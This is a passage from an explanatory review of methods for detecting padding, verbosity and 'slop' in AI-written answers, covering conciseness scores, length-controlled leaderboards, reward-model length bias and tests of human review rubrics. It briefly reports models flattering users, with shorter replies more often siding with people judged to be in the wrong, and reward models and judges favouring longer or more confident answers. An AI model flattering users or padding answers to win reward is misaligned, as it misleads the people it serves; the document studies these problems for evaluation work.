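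They measured success by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text that a copy-editor called slop than to one that the copy-editor did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best results came from features of sentence structure alone, such as the length of noun phrases and the share of passive verbs, which gave 0.64 with logistic regression and 0.68 with another linear method.

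The researchers suggest that people react to sentence structure without being able to name what bothers them. The evidence is thin. The margins of error were 0.06 and 0.09, and on news articles alone the standard metrics for length, density and repetition did better than sentence structure.

They also gave three language models the copy-editors' full guide and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each text.

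| Model | Kappa with the copy-editors | Texts the model called slop | Share of those that copy-editors also called slop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.01 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.01 | 3% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 7% | 42% |

The copy-editors called 34% of the texts slop, so if a model picked texts at random, about 34% of its picks would be correct. None of the three models did much better than that, and all of them flagged far too few texts as slop.

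The copy-editors barely agreed with each other on the same verdict, so these results don't show that the software failed to detect something obvious. No program can closely match a label that depends so much on who gave it. The three models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have overtaken them, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

Marking passages is a fairer test because the copy-editors agreed more about where the faults were. GPT-5 still did badly. Copy-editors had marked only 14% of the text it marked, and it found 11% of what they had marked. Showing it five worked examples didn't help. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, scored 32% and 30% on the same two measures.

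When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it marked faults in about as many news articles as the copy-editors did, but it identified the same articles only about as well as random selection would. GPT-5 marked something in 80% of the articles, and the copy-editors marked something in 82%. Of the articles GPT-5 marked, 81% also had a human mark, and GPT-5 marked 83% of the articles with human marks. Choosing 80% of the articles at random would give similar figures, about 82% and 80%.

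Most of the explanations o3-mini gave for its marks were about low information density, and few covered the problems with relevance, coherence and tone that the copy-editors often marked. This may partly explain the mismatch. The scores of a reward model for writing quality, which other researchers had trained on expert judgments, correlated only weakly with the slop verdict, at 0.25 for news and 0.15 for short answers.

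### A conciseness score without a model answer

Borisov and colleagues' verbosity score requires someone to write the shortest sufficient answer to every question. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, tried to avoid that work by having a language model shorten each answer in three ways. The model writes a summary in new words, selects the most relevant sentences, and deletes every word it considers unnecessary. A second prompt checks whether each version keeps the original meaning and all the names and dates. The formula in the paper simplifies to

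score = average length of the three versions / length of the original

A score of 1 would mean that no words could be cut. But the paper's definitions are ambiguous, and under another reading the formula gives the share of words removed, so anyone using the score should check on a few answers whether a high score means concise or wordy.

For answer B about bread, a model might write the 16-word version, select the two useful sentences (34 words) and prune the text to 15 words. These average 21.7 words, so the score is 21.7/89 = 0.24. Answer D should score much higher, because its vague sentences don't repeat each other and are hard to shorten. The score measures how much of an answer a model can remove, not whether the rest is useful.

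To check the score, Ghafari and colleagues used questions and answers based on 50 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o rewrote the answers to add filler and repetition but no new facts. Three people then rated the answers for conciseness from 1 to 5 and chose the more concise answer in each pair. The researchers tried the method with four language models.

| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings | Agreement with human choices in pairs |
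|---|---|---|
| Shortening, GPT-4o | 0.628 | 90% |
| Shortening, Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.537 | 94% |
| Shortening, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.518 | 94% |
| Shortening, Mistral Large 2 | 0.473 | 94% |
| Asking a model directly | −0.108 | 39% |

The score clearly did better than asking a model how concise an answer was. But the researchers had told GPT-4o to make the padded answers "notably longer", so a program that picked the shorter answer might also have agreed with people in nearly every pair. They didn't compare the score with a word count, so the 94% doesn't show that the method recognises padding rather than length. A harder test would use pairs like answers A and B, which differ in padding but not in length.

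Ghafari and colleagues, who work at an Australian bank, also point out that financial answers may need regulatory disclosures that a model would classify as redundant. Someone has to know the rules to see that they must stay.

### Linear models and model judges

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) combined nine features to predict which of two long answers people prefer. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, they collected 1.3 million human preferences between answers to 300,000 questions. They scored both answers in a sample of 5,074 pairs on each feature and trained a logistic regression on the differences between their scores.

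The regression was right 68.3% of the time. GPT-4o was right 69.4% of the time when judging the answers directly, and two other models scored 68.3% and 68.4%. With roughly 1,400 test pairs, chance alone could produce differences this small. Giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine features raised its accuracy only to 69.8%.

| Feature | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.591 |
| Completeness | 0.407 |
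| Conciseness | 0.175 |
| Use of examples | 0.121 |
| Fluency | 0.092 |
| Factuality | 0.052 |
| Specificity | 0.042 |
| Grammar | −0.038 |
| Relevance | −0.308 |

Most of these features aren't counts, so the result doesn't show that a few counts can replace a model judge. Language models scored coherence, completeness, relevance and fluency, detected examples and helped to check facts. The regression is simple only in how it combines their judgments. Its main advantage is that a reader can see which features most influenced the decision.

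Relevance can have a negative weight even if people don't prefer irrelevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers may get high relevance scores without being the ones people like. The features may also overlap. If complete, coherent answers are usually relevant too, the regression may overweight completeness and coherence and offset the excess with a negative weight for relevance. The weights also depend on each feature's scale, so 0.121 for a yes-or-no item about examples isn't directly comparable with 0.175 for conciseness on a five-point scale.

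When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter one in 171. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar imbalance (248 to 184), and Llama 4 Scout a smaller one (232 to 199). Jahan and colleagues say their regression is free of this bias, but they give these counts only for the language models. A longer answer can get a higher completeness score, so the regression could favour length too.

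The human preferences are also a rough guide to quality. About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the researchers counted one reply as preferred if it was posted later than another and still got more votes. People vote for jokes, familiar names and opinions they share, as well as for good answers. This may partly explain why no method reached 70%.

### Adjusting results for length

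Instead of measuring padding in each answer, a team can estimate how much length affects reviewers' choices and subtract that effect. The team that trained a model to summarise Reddit posts in 2020 did this because its summaries were longer than the human-written ones. Its logistic regression used the identities of the two writers and the logarithm of the ratio of the summary lengths:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + b × ln(L_A / L_B)))

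Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two writers, L_A and L_B are the lengths of their summaries, and b is how strongly length affects the choice. This is the Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for length. After fitting it to the reviewers' choices, the team set the length term to zero to predict reviewers' preferences between summaries of equal length.

Suppose writer A's strength exceeds B's by 0.4, the length coefficient b is 0.8, and A's summaries are twice as long. The length term is 0.8 × ln 2 ≈ 0.55, so the predicted chance that reviewers will choose A is 72%, compared with 60% at equal length. In the actual study, adjusting for length reduced the preference for the trained model's summaries, but reviewers still preferred them to the human-written ones.

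Public rankings of chatbots use the same idea. AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare each chatbot's answers with a baseline model's, and its length-controlled version estimates how often the chatbot would win if the answers were equally long. Researchers still use this version. Lamparth and colleagues reported length-controlled win rates in their 2026 tests of corrected reward models.

On the Arena leaderboard, formerly Chatbot Arena, the public votes between two models' answers. In 2024, LMSYS, which then ran the leaderboard, introduced "style control". Arena describes the first version as a Bradley–Terry regression with four extra features: answer length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates a coefficient for each feature and a strength for each model. LMSYS (2024) reported that on hard prompts the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet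 into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B up to third.

The list of features has grown since then. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added a control for sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another public leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. In February 2026, Arena open-sourced the software that computes its rankings, so outsiders can inspect the calculation.

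Adjustments like these are useful for ranking models over thousands of votes but much less useful for judging one answer. For answers A and B about bread, the length term is zero, so the adjustment doesn't reveal the padding in B.

### Useful content that disappears with the padding

The main objection to length adjustment is that the coefficient b doesn't separate the effect of padding from that of content. Suppose two models write without padding. One gives six useful points in 120 words, and the other gives three in 60. Reviewers who judge only by useful points will choose the longer answer. If useful points and words always rise together like this, the regression can attribute the whole preference to length, and the adjusted result will be a tie. The longer answer then loses credit for its extra points even though no reviewer was biased.

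In the 2020 team's data, reviewers scored news summaries from 1 to 7. The first three sentences of each article, copied unchanged, averaged 6.23. The news sites' own highlights, which were about a third shorter, averaged 5.54. Adjusting the copied sentences to the highlights' length lowered their score to 5.68, removing about 80% of their lead.

The team then looked at the 20 of 143 comparisons in which reviewers had preferred the copied sentences by at least three points. They had to read the summaries to find that the highlights had left out a key point in 13 of these comparisons and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10. Leaving out a key point is a fault in content, but it also makes a summary shorter, so the length adjustment partly discounted it.

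The same data suggest that one coefficient can't describe the value of length for every writer. An extra 100 characters was associated with 0.14 more points for the highlights, which averaged 314 characters, but with 0.87 and 1.28 more points for two models whose summaries averaged 175 and 166. This makes sense if the first extra sentence adds something important and later ones add less. A correction based on an average coefficient will then subtract too few points from some writers and too many from others.

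Extra words can also be necessary, as in the safety plans in *DistressBench*, so an adjusted ranking is best read alongside the unadjusted one. If a model drops several places after the adjustment, its answers may be padded or unusually thorough, and reviewers can read a sample to find out which.

### When pressure moves to another feature

Adjusting a ranking changes only the ranking. Adjusting a reward score changes what the model learns to write, and this can cause new problems. In the experiment on bias substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the reward

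adjusted reward = reward score − λ × tokens / 100

They trained the model four times at each of three λ settings (0, 4 and 8). At λ = 8, each extra token subtracted 0.08 points.

| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (area under the curve) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
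| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

A team that tested only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the damage, because answers were 17% shorter and accuracy did not fall.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the penalty, which discourages expressions of doubt because they take up space. Reward models also tend to favour confident answers. This explanation fits the results but doesn't fully account for the loss of accuracy. The penalty may also have discouraged the model from writing out information that would have helped it reach the right answer. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

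Shorter replies can also be more flattering. The researchers examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and questions. Explaining to someone why they were wrong takes more words. A team that selected the shortest replies to avoid padding would therefore also select more replies that tell people what they want to hear.

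Averages can also hide a failed correction. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method for removing the link between length and reward in five reward models. Across all questions, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, the four newer models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them this link was stronger than the original one. On school mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher. Best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same question, so the link within each question is the one that affects which answer is selected.

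They distinguish two ways in which a correction can go too far. If it is only too strong, a weaker version may fix it. If it removes a feature that carries real information about quality, weakening it usually won't help, because that information is lost along with the bias. Length often carries such information, as the missing key points in the news highlights show.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy when checking a retrained model's answers. They also recommend repeating the check with a second starting model, because the same reward correction can succeed with one model and fail with another.

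### Dividing the work

Software is best at sorting answers and finding patterns that no reviewer could remember, but reviewers are needed to decide whether a passage helps the reader. The method below for combining the two is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole.

A team first runs the metrics on all its answers and groups them by length and by share of repeated phrases. It then draws a random sample from every group, including those that look fine. Suppose a repetition metric flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers. Reviewers read 100 flagged answers and find 60 padded, then read 100 unflagged answers and find 20 padded.

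| | Answers | Padded in a sample of 100 | Estimated padded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the metric | 1,000 | 60 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 20 | 1,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 2,400 |

The metric is useful here because a flagged answer is three times as likely to be padded, but three quarters of the padded answers are not flagged. A team that reviewed only flagged answers would miss them, and many would probably be padded in ways that word matching doesn't detect, such as paraphrase or vague generalities.

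Word counts can also help a team choose pairs for comparison. If both answers are about the same length, reviewers can't simply pick the longer one, so their choices will depend more on content. The team should also include pairs of different lengths, because high-reward answers often differ in length and reviewers need to judge whether the extra words are worth reading.

Software can search hundreds of answers for templates and give reviewers a list of recurring patterns, with a few examples of each. This is more reliable than expecting a reviewer to notice the patterns after reading ten answers. Reviewers then decide whether each pattern helps or just fills space.

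Reviewers should judge each answer before they see any metric, because someone who has just read that an answer is "38% redundant" may look for redundancy and find it. If a reviewer's judgment and the metric differ widely, a second reviewer can read the answer without knowing either result. Some of these differences will come from reviewer mistakes, such as missing a repeated sentence. Others will come from answers like the cleaning instructions, where the repeated words are the ones the reader most needs.

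## Testing a rubric on answers whose differences are known

Reviewers can agree with each other and still misjudge what helps a reader. To test whether a rubric is valid, a team needs answers for which it already knows the right verdict. It can make these by changing one thing in a good answer, then check whether reviewers using the rubric respond to the change as they should.

### Five changes to one answer

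Take a short answer to the bread question, for the same reader at home with an ordinary loaf:

> Keep bread at room temperature, not in the fridge, where it goes stale faster. Slice and freeze what you won't eat in two days.

This meets both essential needs in 24 words. The table lists five altered versions. Researchers have tested similar changes separately, but the full set is a proposal.

| Change | How to make it | Words | Right verdict |
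|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Add "Storing bread well makes a real difference" at the start and "A little care goes a long way" in the middle | 38 | Same coverage, lower economy, original preferred |
| Restatement | Add "A refrigerator makes a loaf go hard sooner" | 32 | Same coverage, lower economy, original preferred |
| Stock phrases | Add "Great question!" and "Hope this helps!" | 29 | Same coverage, slightly lower economy, original preferred |
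| Omission | Delete the sentence about freezing | 14 | Lower coverage, same economy, original preferred |
| Error | Swap "at room temperature" and "in the fridge" | 24 | Lower coverage, padded correct version preferred |

The test set has to include a pair in which the shorter answer omits something necessary, because reviewers who always favour the shorter answer would pass the tests for padding, restatement and stock phrases. A pair that differs only by a useful repetition, such as a second warning about mixing bleach and vinegar, is another good check, since reviewers should prefer the longer version.

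Reviewers compare the wrong answer with the padded one because a dislike of padding could do the most harm in this comparison. On the scales proposed earlier, the padded answer scores 1 for coverage and 1 for economy, since 14 of its 38 words are unnecessary. The wrong answer scores 0 for coverage and 3 for economy. A team that added the two scores would rank the wrong answer higher, 3 to 2, but could find this mistake before the review began by testing the rubric on this pair.

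The rubric should also be tested for stock phrases, using batches of answers. The team can add the same opening and closing to ten answers to different questions, and a different pleasantry to each of another ten. Reviewers should strike out the additions in both batches but report a template only in the first, where the additions recur.

### Checking that a rewrite changed nothing else

A language model can write these versions quickly, but it may change more than the team wanted. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) had GPT-4o-mini lengthen descriptions of photographs and told it to "use more words but say the same thing as given". In the longer version of one description, which mentioned a man eating a hot dog, the model added that a hot dog is "a popular food item typically consisting of a cooked sausage". Few readers need the explanation, but it is new information,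 so a reviewer who gave credit for it wouldn't be responding to length alone.

Stricter instructions help somewhat. To shorten a text, *VoirDire* (2026) tells the model to remove only redundancy and filler, and to "keep every fact, number, name and claim". Someone still has to check the result, and another model can't always do that well.

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested four models as checkers on 80 passages, each with one planted change of meaning, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". The checkers saw the change in the original passage, and then in a version that kept the altered sentence but reworded the rest. They also checked the reworded version with a short list of things to look for, including qualifications, frequency, scope and cause. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the altered passage.

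| Checker | Rest of passage unchanged | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The checklist made a large difference, but it may also make checkers reject good rewrites. With it, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading was new. Kaliutau didn't test the checklist on full paraphrases that kept the meaning. A separate review of 24 rewrites found a possible shift beyond the planted one in 20 of them, although the model was told to keep every claim.

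Planted errors are easier to control because they can be very small. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a check that accepts a wrong version only if it replaces a single value and changes nothing else. Changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends" fails because it adds a condition. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) used larger faults but kept lengths nearly equal on average. Across their 784 pairs of answers about law, policy and compliance, the flawed answer averaged 1.01 times the length of the good one. Three law students, supervised by attorneys, reviewed every pair.

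People can disagree about planted changes too. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), people judged whether each edit to a research paper affected its soundness, was plausible and was as small as possible. They disagreed about 40% of the edits to conclusions, partly because it was unclear whether inserting a word such as "significant" made a claim wrong.

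For a rubric test, two people who won't serve as reviewers could each list the claims in both versions and compare their lists. If they find an unintended difference, or can't agree whether there is one, the team would drop the pair. When a model writes the padded version, it should also rewrite the plain version, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, so that both carry traces of rewriting. This procedure is a proposal, but Kapur and colleagues did something similar. They asked a separate group which descriptions were more specific, and the group picked the ones written to contain more information, so readers could see the intended difference.

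### The expansion and truncation test

A reviewer who prefers a long answer may like length or may have noticed that the short answer leaves something out. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) separated these two explanations for model judges by using two sets of answer pairs.

- In 50 expansion pairs, a model rewrote an answer to add elaboration but no new facts. The answers averaged 64 words before and 178 after.
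- In 25 truncation pairs, a program cut a full answer down from an average of 485 words to 182, stopping at the end of a sentence.

A judge who only likes length will choose the longer answer in both sets. One who recognises completeness will choose the longer answer in the truncation pairs but not in the expansion pairs. A judge who responds to neither will choose the longer answer about half the time in both sets. A judge who always prefers brevity, a case Soumik doesn't discuss, would choose the shorter answer in both.

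For the expansion pairs, the length preference is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither side. The judges ran once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that required step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria.

| Model judge | Length preference, plain prompt | Length preference, reasoning and criteria | Full answer chosen in truncation pairs, plain prompt |
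|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored longer answers. Soumik concludes that Claude preferred concise ones, but 50 pairs are too few to establish that. If Claude never called a tie, the margin of error is about ±0.28, so its score of −0.12 is compatible with no preference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

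Four of the five judges moved towards longer answers when they had to reason and score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The rubric may be the cause, since it rewarded what answers included and had no criterion about padding, but it may not be, because GPT-4o's preference for longer answers rose almost as much, to +0.26, when it had to reason without the criteria.

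The test pairs also had faults. Sixteen of the 50 "expansions" came out shorter than the original, and Soumik kept them and scored them by actual length. In those pairs, choosing the longer answer means choosing the original, so it doesn't show a preference for padding. Discarding them would have been better. The truncation pairs were easy to judge, because a text that has lost 60% of its words may visibly stop halfway.

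Removing one needed point is a harder and more realistic test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *RubricAtlas* on 30 financial reports, using a rubric organised around the questions a good report should answer. When they deleted the passages that answered one question, a model judge's average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21, while scores for questions that shared none of the deleted text barely changed. Adding 40% more irrelevant or duplicated text did not detectably raise the overall score.

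With so few reports, a rise of up to about 3 points out of 100 could have gone unnoticed. Wang and colleagues also didn't test text that stays on topic but adds nothing, like the padding in answer B about bread. When the judge rescored the unchanged reports, its overall scores fell by 2.5 points on average, so Wang and colleagues measured the effect of padding against those new scores. Human reviewers' scoring can drift too, so they should rescore a few unchanged answers later in the session to detect it.

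### Running the test with people

Soumik treated a tie as the correct answer for every expansion pair, but reviewers whose rubric has a criterion for economy should prefer the unpadded version. Their results should then show a clearly negative length preference and a high success rate on the omissions.

Different reviewers should get the original and padded versions of an answer, because a reviewer who sees one and later the other will remember the first and know what the test is about. Some reviewers should still judge both versions side by side, since Goldberg and colleagues' reviewers, who each saw only one version, gave padded reports higher scores. Comparing the two groups' results would show whether reviewers need to see both versions to notice padding.

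Some participants don't read the answers. In a small check on formatting, Soumik had volunteers choose between answers with headings and bullets and the same content in plain prose. One volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because the order within each pair was random, those choices counted as 14 votes for formatting and 16 for prose, which did not resemble a real preference.

Kapur and colleagues ran the closest test with people. Thirty participants each saw 30 photographs, with two descriptions per photograph, and chose the description they would want if they couldn't see the image. When the dense and padded descriptions were about equally long, people preferred the dense ones. But the instructions had warned them that a long description may contain less information than a short one. The result shows that people can tell density from length after a warning, but not how they would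 choose without one.

### The three-answer test

Fein and colleagues gave reward models sets of three mathematics answers. The same sets can show whether length overrides correctness for human reviewers. Reviewers should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. To get a correct and a wrong answer of similar length, the researchers had a small model attempt each problem 100 times and picked one of each.

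A rubric passes only if reviewers usually choose the correct answer, whether it is concise or verbose, and their success rates for the two forms are close. Close rates alone are not enough, because reviewers could do equally badly on both forms. Fein and colleagues found that length swayed all five reward models, then edited the models to remove the signal for length. AllenAI-Llama-8B then chose the verbose correct answer over the wrong one 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, with little change for concise answers. The gap also almost closed for DeBERTa, the oldest model, but its success rates ended at 45.8% and 46.6%, no better than chance.

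The prompt asked for more explanation and context, so the verbose answers weren't pure padding. A pupil might want that, so the test can show whether length outweighs correctness, but not whether reviewers recognise filler. The test also has no long wrong answer. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs long correct answers with short wrong ones, and short correct answers with long wrong ones. In its hardest cases, the correct answer is a single line and the wrong one is a long, well-organised chain of reasoning.

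Human reviewers need questions whose answers they can check, or the team has to give them the correct solution. Otherwise a failure might only mean that nobody worked out the correct answer. Each reviewer should also see only one pair from each set of three, because seeing the correct answer would reveal which one is wrong.

### A plan for reviewing high-reward answers

Once a rubric passes these tests, a team can use it to check whether high reward scores reflect real quality or verbosity and templates. The plan below is a proposal, and its numbers are examples.

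1. Choose 100 prompts and generate many answers to each. From each prompt, take one answer with a reward score in the top tenth and one from the middle of the range.
2. Where possible, choose two answers whose lengths differ by less than 10%. Where that isn't possible, keep the pair and record which answer is longer.
3. Hide the reward scores and the name of the model, and put the two answers in random order.
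4. Give 20 of the pairs to all four reviewers and divide the other 80 among them, so that each reviewer judges 40.
5. Mix in pairs with known differences.
6. Separately, give reviewers sets of ten high-reward answers and ten lower-reward answers to different questions, and ask them to note recurring wording and layouts.

Using the same prompts for both groups keeps easy questions from making one group look better. Balancing length matters because even small differences in length can be associated with the verdict. When model judges compared summaries in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer one won about 74% of the time, although the winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average.

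If a model's high-reward answers are usually twice as long as its others, the few that can be matched on length are unusual. The team should therefore add a random sample of unmatched pairs and report it separately.

Reviewers also need the option to call a tie. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people rated two answers as equal but a model judge picked a winner, the model picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. People forced to choose between two equally good answers may also favor the longer one, though that experiment didn't test this.

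Translation researchers already include pairs with a known difference in quality in human reviews. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), every 100 segments came with 12 deliberately damaged ones, and each reviewer saw both the damaged and the original version in shuffled order. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), reviewers who marked errors and then gave an overall score rated the original higher in 86% of such pairs. With a more detailed scheme that calculates the score from the marked errors, the original scored higher in 78%. A pass mark of 100% would therefore be unrealistic, and the team should choose a lower one before it sees the results.

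### How much 100 choices can tell

Suppose reviewers compare 100 answers with their padded versions and choose the padded version 60 times. If the choices are independent, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 50% to 70%, so the true preference could be strong or almost absent. An exact calculation gives 49.7% to 69.7%, which just includes an even split.

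Choices by the same reviewer are rarely independent, because someone who likes long answers will tend to choose them again and again. If each reviewer makes m choices, and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same reviewer, the 100 choices are worth only

100 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table assumes ten reviewers who make ten choices each.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent choices | 95% interval |
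|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 0.1 | 53 | 47% to 73% |
| 0.3 | 27 | 42% to 78% |

With only ten reviewers, even the wider intervals are slightly too narrow. At a correlation of 0.1, ten reviewers can't bring the margin below about 10 points, however many pairs they judge, so it is better to recruit more reviewers than to collect more choices from the same people. The same formula applies when several people judge the same prompt, with m as the number of people per prompt.

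A team can resample instead of guessing ρ. It draws reviewers at random with replacement, keeps all of each reviewer's choices together, recalculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. *JudgmentBench* did this 200,000 times with its lawyers to find the interval for the effect of reversing the lengths. Resampling reviewers doesn't account for shared prompts, so the team should also resample prompts and report the wider of the two intervals. Kapur and colleagues' analysis treats every choice as independent, though each participant made 30, so their result is probably less certain than it looks.

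### What to report and what to fix

The report on a trial should include the rubric, the description of the reader, and the numbers of reviewers, prompts and judgments. It should give a separate success rate for each kind of test pair, with an interval and the figures for each reviewer, because a single average could hide the fact that a rubric misses every omission while catching every stock phrase. It should also state how many test pairs the team discarded, how often reviewers called a tie, and how well they agreed on the shared portion. For the high-reward answers, it should report coverage and economy separately, for matched and unmatched pairs.

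The pattern of failures suggests what to change. The table is a proposal.

| Failure on the test pairs | Probable cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers give a restated point extra credit | Two needs on the list overlap | Wording |
| Most reviewers miss an omission | The list of needs leaves it out, or a mere mention earns credit | Wording |
| Most reviewers rank the short wrong answer above the padded correct one | The scoring rule lets economy make up for an error | Wording of the scoring rule |
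| One reviewer misses restatements that the others mark | That reviewer needs practice | Training with marked examples |
| Reviewers miss padding in a single answer but see it beside the original | They have nothing to compare the answer with | Form: use paired comparisons |
| Reviewers miss a template in single answers | One answer can't show it | Form: use batches |

When reviewers misjudge the test answers, it isn't always obvious whether the rubric's wording or the reviewers are at fault. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes how to make criteria worse on purpose, for example by replacing exact requirements with words such as "clear" or "appropriate". A team could give some reviewers the vague version and others the original. If the first group does no worse, the precise wording isn't helping, and the reviewers who have it may not be using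 it.

The team can also keep the answer and change the rubric. Reordering the criteria, or rewording them without changing their meaning, shouldn't affect the verdict. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tests model judges this way. Reversing a criterion should reverse the verdict, but in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) a model judge changed its verdict correctly in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A natural way to adapt this test for human reviewers is to change the description of the reader. If the reader only wants to know whether bread belongs in the fridge, the advice about freezing becomes padding, and a reviewer who gives the 24-word answer the same economy score as before is ignoring the description.

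Splitting a troublesome criterion into smaller ones may not help. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using models to grade open-ended work. A single plain rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, while breaking the criteria down did consistently worse than simpler methods. Human reviewers may respond differently, so the team should rerun the test after each change.

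The rerun needs fresh pairs, because a team that keeps adjusting a rubric until it passes the same twenty pairs may have fitted it to those pairs alone. Dev and colleagues saw this with models, where automatic methods for improving the prompt often overfitted to the artificial examples. Setting aside half the test pairs until the wording is final would guard against this. Dev and colleagues also advise checking model graders against subject experts before using them. Rubric tests also need experts to judge which omissions matter.
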